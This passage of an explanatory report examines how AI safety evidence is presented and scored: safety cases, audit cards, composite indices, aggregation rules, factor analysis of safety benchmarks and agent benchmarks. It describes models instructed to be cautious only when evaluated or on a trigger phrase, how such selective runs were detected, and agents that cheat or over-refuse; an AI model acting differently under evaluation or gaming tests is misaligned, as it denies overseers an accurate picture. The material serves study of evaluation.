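| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 61 |

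The reader then labels confidence in the evidence separately, here as "Medium". Samadi separates the two because a clear, well-organised document can rely on evidence that nobody outside the company can inspect.

Oddly, this claim-by-claim audit ends in a composite score. The eight ratings are more useful than the total, which is a weighted average, so high marks in some categories can offset low marks in others. If the passage had contained nothing about safeguards, scoring 0 instead of 2, but had earned full marks for its threat model and governance, its total would still be 61. Samadi warns that the score is not a certificate, and that a company could mention all eight categories without producing any better evidence.

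*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the auditors rather than, as Samadi does, with the claim. In its template, auditors report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

Staufer and colleagues then rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each point, where 0 meant no information, 1 minimal and 2 comprehensive. The reports scored highest on limitations (an average of 1.30) and on what the auditors had evaluated (1.25). They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35), and lowest on how auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). The ratings measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that there had been no outside review and giving reasons. Still,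 an average of 0.15 means that readers of these reports could hardly ever check for a conflict of interest.

Both templates rely on a person to do the reading. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. It collects published results on safety and other topics, and attaches four signals to them. These show whether someone could reproduce the result, how complete its documentation is, who produced the result, and whether it can fairly be compared with others. Readers can trace each number through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule.

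The project covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same thing, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This disagreement is a problem for both formats. Averaging a disputed result with others won't resolve the disagreement, and neither will listing it as evidence unless the entry explains how the tester got it.

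Regulators have begun to ask for something similar. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most advanced models have to send a model report to the EU's AI Office. In it, they have to justify why the model's severe risks are acceptable, document their evaluations and safeguards, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are in effect defeaters. They also have to update the report when the justification weakens. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, likewise has separate sections for the contents of a model report, its updates and independent outside assessors.

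Under the code, the AI Office gets more than a score, but the public doesn't get the same report, so a buyer still depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

### Box-ticking and confirmation bias

The worst failure of the format so far was in aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft type, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was full of errors, and that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those involved had treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway.

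Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over the safety case, and had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not properly read the reports. Critics of safety cases can fairly say that a long, itemised document gave everyone false confidence. It did so because people relied on the overall verdict instead of going through the items, where they could have seen the open hazards.

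Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that confirmation bias leads people who must show that a system is safe to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little hard evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

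Supporters of itemised checklists reply that recording defeaters and evidence against each claim is meant to force this kind of search. This only partly answers the criticism, because a developer who fills in both sides can choose weak objections and then answer them. The reply is much stronger when an outsider looks for evidence against the claims, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Leveson's criticism is therefore a good reason to care about who writes each part of an entry, but Staufer and colleagues' ratings suggest that reports seldom give enough detail to tell who did.

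Composite scores are also subject to this bias, because whoever chose the tests and weights may have known which models would do well on them.

### Length, selection and weighing

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217 pages, and its model card to 14. Few buyers will read the full report. Samadi (2026) warns in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that length can make a document opaque, and that a comprehensive report can win readers' confidence before they understand its limits. Reuel and colleagues criticise checklists on similar grounds, arguing that they take a lot of mental effort to fill in, that they repeat work teams have already done for system cards, and that developers have not widely adopted them.

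An entry doesn't have to be long, though. The one above on GPT-6.2 Astra takes eight rows, and a reviewer who isn't worried about biological weapons can skip it. Entries of that size could summarise most of the 217 pages. The work of producing them is harder to avoid. Reuel and colleagues fill in their cards automatically and accept partly empty ones, but software can only collect what somebody has published, and documentation for the typical benchmark in their collection was 10.7% complete.

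Developers can also choose which claims to list. A company that is good at blocking biological misuse but bad at stopping its agents from cheating could publish ten careful entries on the first and none on the second. To prevent this, someone else could set the list and require an entry for every item, even a blank one, much as the OpenSSF Best Practices Badge sets fixed criteria for open-source software projects. But a fixed list goes out of date. One from 2023 might well have had no entry for models that recognise when they are being tested. Someone has to keep adding items, just as someone has to revise the formula for a composite score.

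The hardest objection to answer is that a list leaves the reader to weigh the claims. If 17 of 20 claims are well supported and three are in dispute, the reader still has to judge whether the model is safe enough, and Dawes's research suggests that people are bad at combining information in their heads.

Supporters reasonably argue that a release committee doesn't need to combine the claims if it makes adequate evidence for each of the most serious ones a condition of release. If the evidence on biological weapons is too weak, the committee can withhold the model however well it did on the other 19 claims, and can see from the entry what evidence would change the decision. This doesn't help a buyer choose between two models that meet every condition, so the case for a fixed formula still applies there. Trials of surgical checklists can't settle the question, because surgical teams use those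 lists to remember known steps and don't have to weigh conflicting evidence.

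## How combining results changes the ranking

To produce a single safety score, a publisher must decide which test results to include, put them on one scale, weight them and choose a rule for combining them. If the score is a grade, the publisher must also set where each grade begins. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first, even when the test results stay the same. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, covers these choices in ten steps.

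### Three invented models

Suppose a tester sends three models requests for help with fraud, harassment, cybercrime and biological weapons, and records the percentage each model refuses. A higher percentage counts as safer.

| Model | Fraud | Harassment | Cybercrime | Biological weapons | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 40 | 81.25 | 76.5 | 40 |
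| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 99 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 70 |

The last three columns use different aggregation rules. For results x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the rules are:

- Weighted mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- Worst result: the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The table gives all four hazards equal weight, so the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four results. Model A ranks first by geometric mean but last under both of the other rules, while Model B's rankings are the reverse.

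The rankings differ because the mean lets high scores on some hazards compensate for a low score on another. A is 15 points ahead of B on each of three hazards, or 45 points in total, and 40 points behind on biological weapons. The mean weights all four hazards equally, so A ranks higher. If A had perfect scores on the other three hazards, it could refuse only 20% of requests about biological weapons and still tie with B.

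The geometric mean also lets strong results make up for a weak one, but the weaker that result is, the more the others must rise to offset a further drop. With A's results, losing one point on biological weapons lowers the mean as much as losing about 2.4 points on fraud. Even perfect scores on the three hazards other than biological weapons would raise A to only 79.5, which is still below B.

Under the worst-result rule, a high score on one test cannot make up for a low score on another. This suits a reviewer who thinks one serious weakness makes a model unacceptable, but it throws away a lot of information. A model that scored 40 on everything would tie with A. The score also depends on a single test, so the other results can't correct for a fault in that test.

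The geometric mean does not always penalise weak spots. Suppose the publisher records failures instead of refusals, so that A's results become 5, 5, 5 and 60, and lower is better. The geometric means of the failure rates are about 9.3 for A, 11.3 for C and 20 for B. A now ranks first and B last, the reverse of the order that the same rule gave for refusals. On fraud, for example, C's failure rate of 1% is one-twentieth of B's 20%, whereas their refusal rates of 99% and 80% are fairly close.

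### Weights and grade boundaries

Many people would say biological weapons matter more than fraud. If the publisher doubles the weight of the biological result, its share of the score rises from 25% to 40%. A's mean drops to 73, while B and C tie at 80.

Each of the three models can come first under some set of weights. If the other hazards share the remaining weight equally, A leads as long as biological weapons count for less than about 26.5% of the score. C leads from there up to 40%, and B leads above that. A comes first under equal weights, but it would lose that place if the weight on biological weapons rose by about one and a half percentage points, and nobody could judge the importance of biological weapons that precisely.

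The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, whichever method produces them. That includes equal weights, which can look neutral but may only mean that nobody knew what else to use. The handbook also notes that weights in an arithmetic or geometric mean set the rate at which one result trades against another. A publisher who now gives biological weapons a weight of 40% and fraud a weight of 20% accepts that, in an arithmetic mean, a two-point gain on biological weapons makes up for a four-point loss on fraud.

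Small changes to grade boundaries can also affect how models compare. Suppose the publisher labels a mean of 81 or more "strong" and anything from 65 up to 81 "moderate". Model A is strong and model C is moderate, although they are less than a point apart. If the boundary moves to 80, all three models are strong, and the grades no longer show any difference between them. The Future of Life Institute's C grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly hide a difference.

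### Choosing components and putting them on one scale

The choice of tests affects the ranking as much as the weights do. If the publisher leaves out the biological weapons test, A ranks first by a wide margin, with a mean of 95. Leaving out fraud puts B first, and leaving out either harassment or cybercrime puts C first.

Publishers can also include only what somebody has tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them test known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Only two test for unforeseen failures. An index that draws on these benchmarks will mostly cover familiar risks, however carefully its publisher sets the weights.

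The invented results were all refusal rates, so they could go straight into a formula. Results in different units need a common scale first. One popular method, min-max scaling, gives the best model on each test 100 and the worst 0, and places the others in between:

scaled result = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With this scaling, A's mean becomes 69.7, C's 48.8 and B's 41.3. The order is the same as before, but B is now 28 points behind A instead of 1.25. The geometric mean can no longer rank the models, because each is the worst of the three on at least one hazard and so scores zero there. All three get a geometric mean of 0, including B, which refused 80% of requests on every hazard.

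Min-max scores also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose the publisher adds a fourth model that scores 60 on fraud and 75 on everything else. B is no longer the worst on fraud, so its scaled mean rises to 54.1 and it overtakes C, which stays at 48.8. The publisher can avoid this by measuring every model against fixed reference points, a method the OECD handbook also describes.

A published safety score has several of these features. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, combined four results for each of twelve models, using min-max scaling and a geometric mean:

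- how often harmful requests succeeded when wrapped in published jailbreak prompts
- how often replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- how much the jailbreak prompts raised the success rate
- the gap between results on cybercrime and on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 100, which means only that none of the other eleven models beat it on any of the four parts. The best model on a part always gets 100 for it, even if attackers can easily break all twelve. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, scored 0. A zero on any one part makes the total 0, so a reader can't tell from the total whether a model was worst on one part or on all four.

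The score also counts one result almost twice. Half of it comes from the success rate of the wrapped requests and the rise caused by wrapping, which have a correlation of 0.996 and so rank the models in nearly the same order. Pal points out the double counting and offers the score only as a description, not as a calibrated measure.

To deal with double counting, a publisher can drop one of the overlapping results or reduce the weight of both. But a high correlation doesn't prove that two results measure the same thing, so someone also has to look at what each test measures. The OECD gives the example of an index of how ready businesses were for the internet. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they might be separate aspects of adopting the technology.

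Weighting every test equally can still give one risk more weight than the others. If four of the six tests in an average concern jailbreaks, jailbreak results make up two thirds of the score, whether or not the publisher intended this.

### What pass rates leave out

Much of the combining happens before anyone builds an index, because a single benchmark turns hundreds of answers into one figure. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels they use. A plain pass rate can count an insulting reply and a useful answer about weapons as one failure each.

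A pass can also have several causes. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark which records only "refused" or "answered" can't show whether a model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction.

Small models often produce answers that are hard to classify. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 of them with scoring rules that give 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. A model that produces only gibberish therefore gets 0.5, the same score as a model that helps with exactly half of the harmful requests.

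Shaik and colleagues then tried other ways of handling ambiguous answers, such as counting them as harmful, counting them as safe or leaving them out. For 16 of the models, they measured the gap between each model's best and worst rank on two benchmarks. The gap averaged 7.44 places on HarmBench, where 55% of the answers were ambiguous, and 0.75 places on Simple Safety Tests, where 6% were. The rankings of leading models probably change much less, since larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers on another of the benchmarks.

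Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. To estimate this, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse by the share of real chatbot queries that fall into the same category. They took the second figure from WildChat, a large collection of conversations. Their inputs for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, give these results:

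| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are about four points apart, but the expected failures differ by a factor of nearly ten.

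A summary table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and final products for violence and sexual content but not their shares of real queries, so the products don't match the inputs printed beside them. Multiplying those inputs gives 0.15% for violence, where the table has 1.15%, and 0.90% for sexual content, where it has 0.12%. The appendix lists the figures correctly, and the argument still holds.

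Yu and colleagues say that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category but not necessarily when the categories are combined. When the four categories are weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of harmful requests and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct (8B) refused 82.9%. When they are weighted by how common the requests are, Opus would fail about 20 times per thousand queries and Llama about 14. Llama moves ahead because it refused more of the sexual requests than Opus did, and these are by far the most common.

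This doesn't make Llama the safer model. Weighting by frequency alone would give almost no weight to requests about biological weapons, which are rare but could lead to enormous harm. Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of the requests and the severity of the harm.

They illustrate severity with copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, their estimates of how often people try jailbreaks, how often infringement leads to legal action and how much courts award imply a cost of roughly $14,000 a year. Replacing the typical award of $31,591 with an unusually large one of $2.9 million raises that to about $1.3 million. The inputs are rough, and the calculation treats every jailbreak attempt as a copyright request. But if severity is this uncertain where courts have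 set the damages, any figure for a biological attack would be much more of a guess.

The right formula also depends on who will use the result. In a test about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. They estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding where to look first should consider that difference, but a school choosing between the two models should not, because the number of other people using a model doesn't change how it will respond to the school's pupils.

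### Why raters disagree

Investors have used composite scores for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for decades, but rating agencies often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to definitions, because creditworthiness means the probability of default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is. People also disagree about what makes an AI model safe, so AI safety scores have the same difficulty.

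To find out where the disagreement came from, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the formula behind each rating. They then split the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | Meaning | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies measure the same thing differently, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
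| Scope | Agencies include different things, such as counting lobbying or ignoring it | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give the same things different importance | 6% |

A slight change in weight moved A out of first place in the invented example because A is an extreme case, with three excellent results and one terrible one. Weights matter much less when good results tend to go together, as Dawes found, so the example does not conflict with the small share of disagreement that comes from weights. People who argue over the weights in a safety index may be arguing about the least important cause of disagreement.

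Separating the results doesn't remove the disagreement either. The agencies' average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores, all lower than the 0.54 for the overall rating. One likely reason is that some errors cancel out when an agency averages many indicators, which is an advantage of composite scores. The lower correlations also suggest that reviewers may still disagree when they have a list of items.

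Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced the scores it gave in specific categories. After controlling for the firm and category being rated, they found that this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Experts who grade an AI company on many indicators could easily do the same, which would make their grades less independent than they look. Automated tests are less prone to this bias.

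Forcing every agency to use one method would make their ratings agree, but wouldn't necessarily make them accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate and researchers would have less reason to improve. They still think the existing ratings contain useful information, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns.

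### The case for a dashboard

A well-known objection to composite scores comes from a 2009 report by a commission on measuring economic and social progress, led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. It said that combining a country's current well-being and its sustainability into one number was like adding a car's speed to its remaining fuel. The driver needs both figures, and their sum is useless. In later recommendations published by the OECD, the chairs of a follow-up group wrote that no single metric will ever be a good measure of a country's health, and called for a dashboard of indicators.

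The analogy works well for a developer or a release committee. A driver who is low on fuel has to fill up, and one who is going too fast has to brake. A developer might likewise improve its filters if biological safeguards are weak, and change how it trains the model if an agent cheats. The developer can't tell from a single score which of these to do. The analogy works less well for a buyer, who is choosing between cars and has to weigh a better result in one respect against a worse result in another.

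The commission recommended that statistical offices publish the information people need to build their own indices, so it didn't reject composites altogether. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* says the commission never explained why anyone should want a single summary measure, and calls the commission's failure to link well-being with sustainability the weakest part of the report. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) included a dashboard and headline indicators in its report, and discussed aggregate indices in a separate box.

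According to IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), people who build a dashboard without a theory of what they are trying to achieve find it very hard to combine the parts later, and usually fall back on conventional weights. Its example is the Human Development Index, which weights its components equally because nobody has a reason to do otherwise. IPSP prefers to start with a theory of the overall goal and use it to choose the indicators. For AI safety, Yu and colleagues' formula of failure rate, frequency and severity moves towards this approach, although reliable figures for severity are missing where they matter most.

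The OECD handbook, published a year before the commission's report, already addresses this kind of objection. It sets conditions for building a composite properly, without trying to settle whether composites are good or bad in themselves. Publishers should explain why they chose each component, document their data and weights, and let readers break the score down into its parts. They should also test whether the ranking holds when the components, scaling, weights or aggregation rule change. The handbook accepts that composites may disguise serious failings, but links that danger to a lack of transparency.

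That reply is only partly convincing, because publishing the formula lets a careful reader discover that A's 81.25 includes a 40 for biological weapons, but doesn't stop the other results from making up for the 40 or help a reader who looks only at the ranking. The demand for testing is more useful. A could come anywhere from first to last in such tests, so a publisher who followed the handbook would have to report that A's first place depends on the formula.

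## Whether safety tests measure one thing

A composite score describes a model well if results on different safety tests rise and fall together. A buyer who knew only that a model scored 80 overall could guess fairly well how it did on each test. If the results vary independently, two models with the same score can have quite different weaknesses. If better results on one test tend to come with worse results on another, a model can improve on the first and decline on the second while its average barely changes.

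Researchers can give many models the same safety tests to find out whether the tests measure one trait or several. So far, they have found that the tests measure at least two separate traits, and that refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones.

### From answers to traits

Psychologists developed item response theory for human exams. Applied to AI, it treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as an exam question, or item. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model earns the point on an item:

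P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. "Ability" can be any trait, including a tendency to refuse. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of earning the point. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

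Researchers estimate all three numbers from a table of which models passed which items. A plain pass rate counts every item equally, even one that almost every model passes. In the two-parameter model, items that separate models sharply have more influence on the estimate.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between whole tests to look for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could produce those correlations. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies the method to language models, describes it as separating the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each one. A single score loses little information if one factor explains nearly all the differences between models.

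Capability tests come fairly close to measuring one thing. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on 10 capability benchmarks.

### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

The figure for safety is much lower. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two 69% and three 77%.

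The single factor also fitted the data badly. It scored 0.32 on one common measure of error, where researchers usually want less than 0.06. Three factors also missed that standard but passed another common test of fit, which one and two factors failed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are scored | Factor |
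|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
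| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so a model's result on one is a good guide to its result on the other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77, which means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

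The factors may partly reflect how researchers scored the answers. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusals, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. All four benchmarks scored by an AI judge belong to one factor, and both scored by phrase matching belong to another.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that some with the same design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. But the scoring method alone wouldn't explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other three benchmarks scored by an AI judge, whereas a trade-off between refusal and over-refusal would.

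Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are also cautious about the third factor. They treat "at least two" factors as the robust finding, and say that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together and are not necessarily validated constructs. In their check on the individual prompts, adding a second trait improved predictions for unseen models more than twice as much as adding a third.

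The sample also contains no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, and at 134 models it is small compared with the samples used in human testing. The eight benchmarks mostly concern refusals, so an index that also covered cheating at office work might need more factors. The researchers did not test whether any of the traits predicts harm once a model is in use.

They advise evaluators to report separate results where benchmarks measure different things, to justify the weights in any composite score, and to check whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones. A publisher could produce a profile of three results with far fewer prompts than one long benchmark uses. Three tests of 25 prompts each, less than 2% of the full set, ranked unseen models much as the full results did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 for the three traits. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*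 (2026) reports that choosing prompts to suit each model cut the number needed about a hundredfold on some benchmarks.

Answers to individual prompts also contain information that is lost in any total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Models in these selective runs gave unlikely patterns of answers, failing easy items and passing hard ones. A check for these patterns caught at least 80% of the selective runs under every wording of the instruction, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

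The same check caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest. All these models were following instructions, and a model trained to deceive evaluators might be harder to catch.

### Strictness and the refusal trade-off

A model that refuses everything declines 100% of harmful requests and answers 0% of harmless ones. A second model refuses 65% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones. If the two results have equal weight, the first model scores 50 and the second scores 70. If refusals of harmful requests count for 70% of the score, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 68, so the first ranks higher even though it answers nothing.

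No developer would release a model that refused everything, but the same formula also rewards smaller increases in refusals. If refusals carry 70% of the weight, a model that gains one point on harmful requests can lose up to 2.3 points on harmless ones before its overall score falls.

An equal-weight average of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks would favour refusals even more, because five of them reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would average 83 out of 100 across those six. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which plots 11 models by safety and usefulness, suggests that one model's apparent safety may partly reflect blanket refusal.

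Because these results conflict, the choice of weights matters far more here than it did in Dawes's studies. If the two results have a correlation of −0.67, an index that gives double weight to refusing harmful requests and one that gives double weight to answering harmless requests have a correlation of only 0.28. If the results have a correlation of −0.77, the correlation between the indices falls to 0.08, so they would produce almost unrelated rankings. These figures are only a rough guide to any real index, because they are based on estimated traits rather than the percentages that a publisher would average.

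Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard more coherent by reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores. The correlation between the ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts and the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. However, the reversed version gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. It measures strictness very well, but a buyer rarely wants the strictest model, so a composite can pass a statistical test of coherence and still be useless for choosing a model.

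Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a better way to describe tendencies that can be too strong as well as too weak. In the two-parameter formula, more of a trait never hurts. They replace its S-shaped curve with a hill, so that a model does best when its tendency lies within a band:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

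The band runs from l to u, and A scales the curve's peak to 1. The formula was tested on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, but not on refusals.

To handle refusals correctly, a model must be strict enough to refuse a harmful request but not so strict that it refuses a harmless one. If it starts refusing the harmless request before it is strict enough to refuse the harmful one, no level of strictness will work, and the developer has to make the model better at telling the requests apart. A reviewer can see which models do this well by comparing their refusal rates on harmful requests with their over-refusal rates.

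### Rankings that disagree

The benchmarks in the factor analysis mostly test how models respond to single requests. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, agree even less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three benchmarks on 18 models from 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and says which were unsafe
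- InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection
- AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when a user asks

Four of the models show how much the rankings differ. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe.

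| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Across all the models with results, the correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

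Noise in the choice of test items is unlikely to explain why the benchmarks disagree, because two halves of the same benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement, since the benchmarks test different behaviour, and they don't take it as a sign that any benchmark is invalid. They conclude only that a developer choosing a model for an agent can't use one of these scores in place of another, which seems right.

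AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails, so the high safety score of a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B might be partly due to incompetence.

Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation disappeared when they had 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Any pattern in a table of six or seven models could also be due to chance.

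Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 newer models on four agent benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. The rankings scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings average about 0.25. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them.

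Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

Profiles and checklists can also group together tests that don't measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and found that the rankings often agreed only weakly, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure the same concept. One of the benchmarks may be faulty, or their designers may have defined the concept differently. Either way, a column headed "prompt injection" could mislead a reviewer almost as much as a composite score, though an itemised entry can at least name the benchmark and describe the attack.

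Buyers can find it hard to rank even two models by safety. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared Borealis and Gemma 3 for use in Norwegian public services in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. They recommend reporting the rate of critical failures alongside average scores.

### Safety or general ability

Two safety benchmarks can also agree only because both reward knowledge and reasoning. A more capable model will then do better on both, even if its developer has done no safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

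One study gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main pattern in the model's results on general benchmarks, and compared this score with the model's safety results. The study scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
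| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

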